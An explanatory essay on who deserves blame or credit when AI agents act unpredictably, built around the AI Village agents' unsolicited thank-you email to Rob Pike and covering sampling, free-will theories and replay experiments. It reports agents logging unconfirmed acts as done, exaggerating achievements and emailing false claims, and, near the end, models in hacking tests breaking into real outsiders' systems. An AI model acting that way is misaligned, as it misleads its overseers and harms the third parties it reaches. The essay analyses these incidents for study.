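# Blame and Credit for Unpredictable Choices by Artificial Agents

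## What are unpredictable choices, blame and credit?

Artificial agents are software systems or robots that pursue a goal over several steps and choose their actions without a person approving each one. Some of those actions surprise even the people who built or launched the agent. When a surprising action turns out badly or well, people ask who should get the blame or credit. Blaming or crediting someone for an outcome means judging that they deserve criticism or praise for it, which goes beyond saying that they caused it. Philosophers developed the conditions for blame and credit with humans in mind, and it is not obvious how those conditions apply to a system that one company trains, another organisation launches and nobody steers. A small, well-documented case from December 2025 raises most of these difficulties.

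### The kindness emails

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language models from several companies each operate a computer with internet access, an email account and a shared group chat. It began in April 2025 with four agents and has since grown to 27, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The organisers set a goal, usually a new one each week. They rarely intervene after that, co-creator Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*.

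On 22 December 2025, a kickoff message gave ten agents a holiday goal of doing as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that it was welcome. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message, which urged the agents to try many different directions in parallel and did not mention email.

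The agents answered some requests from viewers and offered technical support. They also sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. One went on Christmas Day to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language and of UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the Village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address through a little-known feature of the code-hosting site GitHub. Over about six minutes it filled in the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, pressed send, and checked that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It then logged the act as complete, although under the organisers' rule it was not, because Pike had confirmed nothing. Another agent, GPT-5.2, told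 a teaching non-profit that no reply was needed, waiving in advance the confirmation that the rule required.

Pike's public response was mostly profane and included the line "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. AI Digest's narrative of the week, which a language model wrote and may contain errors, also records one warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

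The agent logged the message to Pike as an expression of appreciation. Willison considered it spam and faulted the decision to let agents write to strangers without human review. Binksmith replied that the wasted time was probably minimal, but conceded that the team should probably have told the agents sooner to stop sending unsolicited email. Binksmith also defended watching how agents pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important", a remark Hawking quoted in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*. Some onlookers blamed Anthropic because the emails carried its model's name, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. By May 2026, Willison (2026) was calling the Pike message "just an unwanted email" compared with a newer experiment in which an agent had bothered suppliers and the police.

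### How a language-model agent reaches an action

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Pike helped design a crude forerunner of this method. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) recalls a 1980s program that posted to an online discussion group, picking each next word at random from the words that had followed the previous two in its source text. Modern models use a trained network instead of that program's lookup table.

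A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates. The system divides every score by $T$ before applying the softmax. For two options A and B with scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, the probability of A is

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A/T}}{e^{z_A/T}+e^{z_B/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2 points more than B. At temperature 1, the system picks A 88% of the time and B 12%. At temperature 0.5, the gap counts as 4 points, and the system picks A 98% of the time and B 2%. The ranking stays the same at any temperature above zero. Mistral, a French AI company, tells its users to expect more predictable answers at low temperatures and more varied ones at high temperatures.

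Small chances of taking a less likely option add up over a long task. If an agent faced twenty independent choices like this one, it would take the most likely option every time in about 8% of runs at temperature 1 and about 70% at temperature 0.5. Real choices are not independent, and some are more lopsided than others, but the calculation shows why a model with strong preferences may still rarely repeat a long run exactly.

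To make an agent, engineers put the model in a loop. Binksmith explains that in the Village, the model receives a prompt containing the organisers' instructions, its own saved notes and the most recent events. It replies in a fixed format that selects a tool, for example "click at these coordinates" or "type this text". A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends back a new prompt. About every forty actions, the system prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and the agent then starts a fresh session with only its notes. The email to Pike therefore resulted from many small draws, each of which depended on text that earlier draws had produced.

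### Where the unpredictability comes from

Whether an event is unpredictable depends on who is observing, what they know, and the level of detail they are trying to predict. Sampling is the obvious reason an observer might fail to predict an agent. It is also the easiest to remove in principle, because the system can take the top-scoring token each time, which many providers offer as "temperature 0".

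In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not make a hosted model repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the answer: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size depends on the traffic at that moment, and it changes the order of the additions. Occasionally the tiny difference in the result changes which token ranks highest. In the company's test, which tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) summarises, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the engineers made the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers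 matched. Anthropic's documentation states that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, and the company's Opus models from version 4.7 onward reject any change to the temperature.

That rounding is deterministic, but its outcome depends on circumstances the user cannot see. Agents are more exposed to these than chatbots because each step feeds the next. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes how small differences in tool responses can send an agent down a different path even when the model always takes its top choice. Saved notes can have the same effect over weeks. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a string of supposed software faults in its notes and came to expect that its next misclick would be a fault too. Tekofsky could not tell whether a fresh copy of the model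 would have behaved the same way.

An agent's choices can also be unpredictable because its developers do not know what tendencies training has produced, and this would be true even if every run repeated exactly. Developers do not write those tendencies line by line. Tekofsky reports that in the Village, OpenAI's agents abandoned their tasks to work on spreadsheets, Google's assumed that working systems were broken, and Anthropic's exaggerated their achievements. The companies clearly had not intended any of this.

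The goal may also leave the means open. "Email Rob Pike" would have left little uncertain except the wording, whereas "do acts of kindness" left almost everything to the agents, as the organisers intended.

Finally, an agent's choices may be unpredictable because it is more skilled than its observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, wins with moves that human professionals would think improbable. A spectator would have to play about as well as AlphaGo to predict each move, but even a weaker player can predict fairly safely that it will beat an amateur.

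In the kindness week, the loose goal probably mattered most and random sampling least, since models from rival companies all chose to send thank-you emails even though each made its own random draws.

### The particular act and the kind of act

That convergence points to a distinction between instances and types, and much of the argument about blame depends on it. An instance is one particular act in all its detail, and a type is the general kind of act it belongs to. Nobody could have predicted on 22 December that Pike would receive six paragraphs about Go and UTF-8 on Christmas Day, but it was much easier to foresee that agents with email accounts and instructions to reach many people would write to strangers.

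The Village's Claude agents had done this before. In November 2025, Tekofsky described in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* how they had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. In a later retrospective, Tekofsky describes much the same limit on foresight, writing that such events "could have been foreseen" but that it is hard to predict how severe a failure will be or what form it will take.

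Studies look for this pattern systematically by running the same agent on the same task many times. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools that an agent uses from the details that it passes to each tool, and hypothesizes that the sequence varies far less. In the Village, the sequence would be finding an address, opening the mail program, writing and sending; the details would be the recipient and the words. The amount of variation may be predictable too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ranked four models by how much their behaviour varied between runs and got the same order for question-answering tasks and software repairs, with Claude varying least and Llama most.

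Developers can forecast even rare types of behaviour. If a harmful response occurs once in 100,000 requests, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of never seeing it, yet it will occur about ten times in a million requests from the public. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate from a small test to a deployment up to a thousand times its size. Such a forecast gives a developer good reason to expect the behaviour but doesn't identify which conversation will produce it.

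We can't say whether something was predictable until we specify the level of detail. An organiser who protests that nobody could have known is usually right about the specific event, but may be wrong about that type of event.

### What makes a system open-ended

In ordinary use a task or system is open-ended if nobody listed its possible results in advance and new ones keep appearing. Hughes and colleagues give the word an exact meaning, relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts (designs, strategies, proofs) and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the artifacts up to time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over any chance in the artifacts. The system shows novelty if

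$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: stop the observer's education at any moment, and whatever artifact is still to come, a later one will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

That is, an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given artifact better. An open-ended system satisfies both inequalities. The researcher Lisa Soros put the idea informally: "we'll be surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

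Noise fails the test, which requires both novelty and learnability. A viewer watching uniform static on a television can learn the distribution of dots, but after that no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the viewer is surprised again but can't use the earlier kinds to predict the next one, so the noise isn't learnable. AlphaGo passes because, over its training, it kept producing strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, and those people did get better by studying.

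Whether something counts as open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a far more knowledgeable alien. AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated 3D world, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training. The kindness week had an open-ended goal in the everyday sense, but it looks modest by this standard, because someone who had read fifty of the thank-you notes could probably have guessed roughly what the next one would say.

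### Cause, responsibility and liability

The email to Pike had many causes, including the kickoff message, the email account, the model's training, GitHub's handling of addresses, and Pike's own published code. Something can cause an outcome without deserving blame for it, as when a storm causes damage. Moral responsibility concerns whether anyone deserves blame or credit for the outcome, and legal liability concerns whether the law can make someone pay or punish them. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even though everyone there took reasonable care, while a person who breaks a promise to a friend may deserve blame but face no legal consequence.

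Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition is that the person had power over the act. If a stranger shoves someone into a shop display, the person who was shoved is not responsible for the broken glass. The knowledge condition is that the person was aware of what they were doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it does not meet this condition, at least if nothing about the bottle looked odd. Some philosophers, including Alfred Mele, treat knowledge as part of control, but most keep the two separate.

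The Village's organisers had a good deal of control. They wrote the goal, supplied the accounts and could message the agents at any time. They later required human approval before an agent contacts a stranger because, Binksmith writes, agents often overestimated how valuable their messages were to recipients. The organisers did not know about the email to Pike, but they knew a fair amount about emails of that type. It is far more doubtful that the agent itself could meet either condition, control or knowledge. If neither the organisers nor the agent meets both, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one is responsible. The same problem arises for credit. If Pike had written back delighted, the organisers could hardly have claimed the email as their own kindness, since they had not known that the agent was writing it.

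## Does unpredictability make a choice the machine's own?

Nobody told Claude Opus 4.5 to write to Rob Pike, but on a view older than electronic computers, that doesn't make the choice the model's own. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. On her view, a result could still be new to everyone without originating with the machine. She imagined setting the engine to work on arbitrary formulas and getting numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of computing, although she doubted that this would be much more than an amusement.

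Alan Turing (1950) considered a version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless. For example, he would assume that the voltages at two points in a circuit were equal, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it.

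This refutes the claim that machines cannot surprise people, but it offers little evidence about whether a machine originated anything. Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to the observer's mind, and replied that being surprised by a person, a book or a machine takes the same mental act. That is true, but a book can surprise its readers without choosing anything.

Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers by studying its earlier ones. Yet someone who had the program's text could have worked out every reply by hand, so the replies were hard to predict only because the observer had not seen the program.

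Turing gives a better reply to Lovelace later in the same paper, when he discusses machines that learn. He says the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. The same is true of the developers of language models. This is a reason to deny that they chose a model's particular act, but it leaves open whether anyone did.

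### Can the designers explain the output?

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) tried to devise a test of whether a machine can originate anything. They complained that the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, had encouraged programmers to build tricks to fool judges. In their Lovelace test, the judges are the machine's designers, who know the tricks. Roughly, the machine passes if its designers cannot explain how it produced its output.

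*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) states the conditions more exactly. The machine must produce the output by a process it can repeat, which rules out hardware flukes. The designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how the machine produced it.

*The Lovelace Test Responds* reproduces an example from Bringsjord and colleagues that shows why the ban on flukes matters. They imagine a factory robot that mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Some designers see the result as the first step towards a cross between a sedan and a sport utility vehicle. Nobody predicted the design, and it may be a good one, but nobody would credit the robot with inventing it. If a hardware fault caused the mistake, the robot can't repeat it at will. If a bug caused it, the robot may keep repeating it, but the programmers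 can explain it once they find the bug.

Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could pass, because anyone with the resources to build it could explain its output given enough time. On this view, even a learning system would fail, because its designer could work out what data would lead to the output.

Whether a large language model passes the Lovelace test depends on what counts as an explanation. Developers can always explain an output in general terms, as a random draw from the probabilities that a trained network computed, and if that is enough, no language model passes. If they have to explain why the agent wrote to Pike and not to some other programmer, they usually can't, but then almost everything a language model writes passes, including its dullest sentences. Better tools for examining networks would also mean that some outputs no longer counted as original, even though neither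 the outputs nor the model had changed. The test therefore seems to measure how well designers understand their machine, which is worth knowing but isn't what Lovelace was talking about.

Riedl's own version drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A judge asks for a type of work that meets certain constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects constraints that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge adds constraints until the machine fails, and the machine's score depends on how far it gets, averaged over many judges. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass, but today's language models can easily write a story like the one in the example. The test is a sensible measure of ability, but a machine could score highly without any of its choices being its own.

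### List's three conditions

It may be more useful to ask first what makes a choice anyone's own, and then whether unpredictability is required. The philosopher Christian List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that it is not. In the March 2025 version, List sets three conditions for free will, meant to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on states that work like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that those states make the difference to what it does.

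A system qualifies if we have good explanatory reasons to view it in this way. In the 2024 draft, List set a stricter test, requiring that the view be indispensable for understanding and predicting the system. Under that earlier test, a workable mechanical explanation could have disqualified a machine even if the explanation was much clumsier than one in terms of goals.

The usual objection to the first condition is that a language model only produces statistically likely text and has no stable beliefs, as its inconsistent answers to different users suggest. List replies, following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate internal picture of the world helps a model predict text, so training may produce one as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode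 where places are and when events happened.

The second condition follows almost directly from the first. An economist who explains why a shopper bought tea assumes that the shopper could have bought coffee, and that she compared the two and picked one. People make the same assumption when they explain a self-driving car's behaviour by its goals, because they want to know why it drove through the junction rather than stopping.

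List gives two tests for causal control. When someone raises an arm to vote yes in a committee, the intention to vote yes passes both. Without it, the arm would have stayed down, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, the arm would still have gone up. The intention therefore controls the act in a way that no exact pattern of firing neurons does, since the arm would also have gone up with a slightly different pattern.

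The kindness week fits this quite well if we look at the type of act. Agents built on different companies' models all sent thank-you emails when given the holiday goal, and without it they would almost certainly not have been thanking programmers on Christmas Day. The goal seems to have made the difference to whether they sent such emails. It explains much less about why Pike in particular received one, which probably also depended on search results and small random draws. On List's account, an agent could have real control over whether it writes to strangers but much less over which strangers it picks.

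### How a deterministic machine can have alternatives

A conventional computer's circuits follow fixed rules, so it is hard to see how a program running on them could ever have a real alternative. List's answer is that alternatives can exist at one level of description and not at another. Let $s$ be a complete description of the circuits and $T(s)$ the one state that follows it. Let $\sigma(s)$ be a coarser description in terms of beliefs, goals and options, which many different circuit states share. For an agent in the coarse state $m$, the possible next states are

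$$\{\sigma(T(s)) : \sigma(s)=m\}.$$

Suppose two circuit states both fit the description "has Pike's address and is considering whether to write", and one leads to writing while the other leads to moving on. Each circuit state has exactly one successor, but the description allows two outcomes, so both options are open at the level of agency.

Anyone who knew $s$ could predict the outcome, so this may look like ignorance again. List would say that the coarse description is more than an approximation, because goals and reasons explain things only at that level. The same applies to human choices if the brain turns out to be deterministic.

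I think that is a fair reply, but alternatives of this sort are common. A tossed coin can land either way given everything people normally know about it, and coins don't choose. List's account must therefore rely mostly on intentional agency and causal control to distinguish choices from events like coin tosses. Philosophers who think that free will needs an open future at the level of physics will reject the argument anyway, because the agent could have done only one thing with $s$ held fixed.

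List's account does not require the agent to be unpredictable at either level. List prefers non-alcoholic drinks and orders one at every restaurant, which friends can easily predict. Each order is still a choice, and it is predictable because List has a reason that the friends understand. By contrast, the Manchester program's replies were very hard to predict, but nobody would say the program chose them.

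Chess computers are a harder case for List. Such a program considers the legal moves and plays the one that scores best on some measure, which sounds like choosing. List excludes it because we can describe it equally well as following a fixed rule from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. List excludes thermostats for the same reason. List would attribute choice only when doing so explains the system better than leaving it out, and adds that this may be true of an AI system so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible.

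Whether a complete mechanical explanation of a large language model is feasible depends on who attempts it. Today's researchers can't produce one, but later researchers might, and it seems odd that their progress could take away the model's free will. List answers that explanatory success can be evidence of a capacity without constituting it, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On that reading, later researchers would be correcting a mistake or explaining how the model chooses, not changing whether it does. The 2025 version therefore keeps choice from depending on the observer, but it makes any verdict on current agents provisional.

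### Do language-model agents qualify?

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, argues that some artificial agents already have free will. His 2025 study, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, builds on List and on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as an agent whenever that helps to predict it. Martela discusses Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Such agents set themselves goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics as results come in. According to Martela, the only viable way to explain either one is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

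Martela calls this functional free will. It does not imply consciousness, or what Martela calls physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. Spitenik does not exist, so its behaviour can't be evidence, and the argument depends mostly on Voyager. Voyager proposes its own tasks, but its designers wrote the overall instruction to discover as many different things as possible.

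*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science in Tehran, argues against List that a goal supplied by a developer does not become the machine's own, however flexibly the machine pursues it. On the two philosophers' view, strong free will would require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which they believe takes conscious experience and emotions such as guilt. List would reply that people didn't choose their genes or upbringing either, so nobody would be free if freedom required control over one's entire history. I find List more convincing about where goals come from. The ability to revise goals is a more plausible difference between people and machines, because a person can come to reject values their parents taught them, and it is unclear how far current agents can do anything similar.

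In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) tried to remove chance by giving language models moral dilemmas at temperature 0. Porter then introduced new considerations, such as a personal relationship or social pressure, and treated appropriate changes of judgment as a sign that the model was responding to reasons. Hosted models still vary a little at temperature 0, but the case for agency doesn't depend on that variation. The evidence is more ambiguous, because a model that changes its verdict under social pressure may be weighing a new reason or simply yielding to the pressure.

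### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

The computer scientist Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees with List that randomness is not free will, but rejects the idea that language models choose at all. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
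3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Models built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, lack both of the capacities in premise 2.
5. Such models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

For the first premise, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed to a course of action and can be asked to answer for it, while the seizure reflects no such commitment.

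The second premise relies on a distinction between two kinds of meaning. A person who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Philosophers call the first kind intrinsic intentionality and the second derived intentionality. Keshet thinks making a promise requires intrinsic intentionality, because the promise has to mean something to the person making it.

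Keshet comes closest to List in the third premise, that free will consists in acting for reasons and owning what one does. On this view, an action can be free even if everyone predicted it.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Keshet concludes that because transformers sample their tokens, the variation between runs comes from random selection and not from weighing alternatives. In Keshet's view, the same is true of models that write out intermediate reasoning, which don't recognise reasons as reasons even if they generate several answers and pick the most common or the highest-scoring.

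A random draw does not seem to be a choice in itself. But Keshet counts always taking the top-scoring token as a sampling method, and a model run that way makes no random draws. Keshet would presumably still deny that such a model chooses, so the main objection must be that nothing the model writes means anything to it. The facts about sampling do little to show that.

#### The replies to functionalism and compatibilism

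Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so anything with the right internal organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states are meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, because their claim concerns what happens between input and output. To answer them, Keshet would have to show that transformers lack the relevant internal organisation, or that no organisation could ever be enough. The philosopher John Searle, whom Keshet cites, holds the second view, which functionalists have disputed since 1980.

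Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world if the agent's actions come about in the right way, usually by responding to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a language model's behaviour. List's point about levels applies here too. People respond to reasons even though their neurons follow chemical gradients, and a statistical mechanism might also implement a response to reasons. Researchers can investigate whether it does by changing the reasons and watching what the model does.

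The inconsistency of models' moral talk is better evidence for Keshet's view. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. People do this too, but others can usually hold them to what they said before.

#### Does sampling play no part in training?

Keshet also claims that "sampling is not used during training and is applied only at inference" (when people use the finished model). This is true of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each token in human-written text from the actual tokens before it. But developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which relies on sampling.

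In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task, a scoring system rewards the result, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an account of training its R1 reasoning model in this way in January 2025. The simplest form of the method changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

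Here $x$ is the task, $y$ an attempt, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model produces that attempt, $R$ the reward, and $b$ a baseline such as the average reward. The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means the attempts are sampled from the model itself. If a model tries eight times to multiply 17 by 24 and gets 408 three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.375. Subtracting this average gives each right attempt a weight of 0.625, which makes it more likely, and each wrong attempt a weight of −0.375, which makes it less likely.

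Turing proposed something similar in 1950, a machine in which a reward signal would make whatever had just happened more likely to happen again. He recommended including a random element, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher.

Keshet's description is therefore out of date in a way that affects the argument. Next-token prediction on human text rewards a model for matching that text, but reinforcement learning can reward it for getting an answer right or making software work. The resulting tendencies come partly from the model's own earlier attempts and their consequences, so it is more plausible to explain its behaviour in terms of goals. This does not show that the model endorses anything, because a developer chose the reward and randomly sampling an output does not amount to a commitment, either during training or afterwards. Keshet could drop the technical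 claim and keep the conclusion, but the case would rest almost entirely on intrinsic intentionality.

### Do living things use chance differently?

In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, Denis Noble and Raymond Noble (2025) argue that chance is part of agency because organisms harness randomness to produce behaviour that is neither fixed in advance nor merely random. They see this at every level, from the channels that let charged particles into cells to the way people anticipate one another. They suggest that choice in living things is more like poker than chess, and is unpredictable even in principle. Adding random numbers to an algorithm doesn't reproduce this, they argue, so current AI cannot be a responsible agent.

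One of Noble and Noble's examples is the immune system, which mutates the genes for its antibodies at a high rate and multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind best. Reinforcement learning broadly follows the same process of random variation and selection. Noble and Noble can still say that organisms do this at many levels at once, whereas a language model draws its random numbers at one point in an otherwise fixed calculation. That difference is real, but it's not obvious why the number of levels should decide who can choose. Their requirement of unpredictability in principle is also hard to reconcile with ordinary cases like List's drinks order.

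### The rollback argument

In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen raised an objection to the idea that chance helps make a choice free. Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing in the past determines which she will do. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, repeating this many hundreds of times. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and the proportions settle down, perhaps to about half and half.

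Everything about Alice was the same at the start of each replay, including her character, her reasons and how hard she was thinking, so nothing about her explains why she lied in one replay and not in the next. It then looks like luck that she told the truth the first time, and it's hard to see how that was up to her. The argument does not show that determined acts are free. Van Inwagen thinks they are not, and concludes that free will exists but nobody understands how it can.

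Nobody can replay Alice's choice, but engineers can nearly replay a language model's by restoring its weights, text and settings and letting it choose again. Suppose the model gives "write to the stranger" a probability of 88% and "leave them alone" 12%. Over 1,000 replays, it will write about 880 times and hold back about 120. The model's instructions, notes and scores are the same in both groups.

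Most software, however, gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. Suppose the formula produces a number between 0 and 1, and the system emails the stranger if the number is below 0.88. The email goes out if the seed gives 0.31 but not if it gives 0.93. With the seed and the rounding held constant, the model will make the same choice in every replay. The system is therefore deterministic, so strictly speaking van Inwagen's argument doesn't apply to it.

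Fixing the seed does not remove the luck, however. The seed may come from the computer's clock, and it has nothing to do with kindness, the stranger or any other reason for or against writing. If the email went out because the number was 0.31 and not 0.93, the result is as accidental from the agent's point of view as if physical noise had determined it. A connection between the agent's reasons and whatever determined the result seems to be what matters, and an arbitrary seed has no such connection.

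Those who hold that free choices are undetermined have several replies, and some suit machines better than others. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that free acts need not have any fixed probability. If so, the proportions in van Inwagen's replays might never stabilize. That reply doesn't work for a language model, because the softmax formula assigns each token an exact probability.

Robert Kane's reply concerns people who are torn between options. In his best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and has to decide whether to stop and help. She wants to help and to reach her meeting, and she is trying to do both. Whichever she does, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own, so the element of chance doesn't make the outcome an accident. A language model's instructions may likewise contain something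 that favours each option. But a 12% probability of holding back is not obviously an attempt to hold back, and Keshet's doubts about commitment have the most force here.

Another reply is that an agent can control the odds without controlling the random draw. If one option scores 10 points more than the other at temperature 1, the model will take the less likely option only about once in 22,000 replays. Chance plays almost no part in that choice, and the act expresses whatever tendencies produced the scores. In a close case, luck may decide the particular act, but that draw did not produce the tendency that made the case close. An agent with an 88% chance of emailing strangers will email many of them whichever random seed it starts from.

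## How can one tell a settled tendency from a fluke?

An observer has to estimate an agent's chance of emailing strangers from its behavior, and usually has only one email to go on. An agent that emails strangers 88% of the time could have sent it, but an agent that does so 3% of the time would also send one occasionally. When a behavior occurs on the only occasion observed, the standard 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

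People are also more likely to hear about surprising acts than ordinary ones. Pike's email became famous because it was odd and Pike was furious. Companies that search for misbehavior face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs that found six in which a Claude model had broken into somebody's real computer systems. A search that large would probably catch an act that occurs once in 100,000 runs, so finding one such act doesn't establish that the model is prone to it.

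Even an accurate rate would not settle what the agent is disposed to do, because dispositions depend on circumstances. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A harmful act may also have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departs from what its makers intended it to value or do. According to the post, researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign reasons for it.

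### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the exercises that went wrong, the prompt said that there was no internet access, and it did not list which systems the model was allowed to touch. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises, the models could in fact reach the internet. Four of them got into systems belonging to outsiders:

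- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security firms' scanners, and the model used what one scanner leaked to enter that firm's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and altered some of it. It made the same mistake in four separate runs.
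- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking on the open internet and broke into an unrelated organisation's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It ended up inside a stranger's machine. Anthropic found this case in August, after its first report.

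The research model then recognised the name of a real company, wrote that the company was out of scope, and stopped. Anthropic noted in July that only the newest of the three models it had examined had stopped unprompted, which was consistent with more advanced models responding better. Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but still listed the stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

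### Replaying the stop

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer assessment that included replays. Its researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times, while another Claude model made up plausible responses from the systems the first model tried to reach. Van Inwagen's imagined replays kept everything the same, but engineers can also change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

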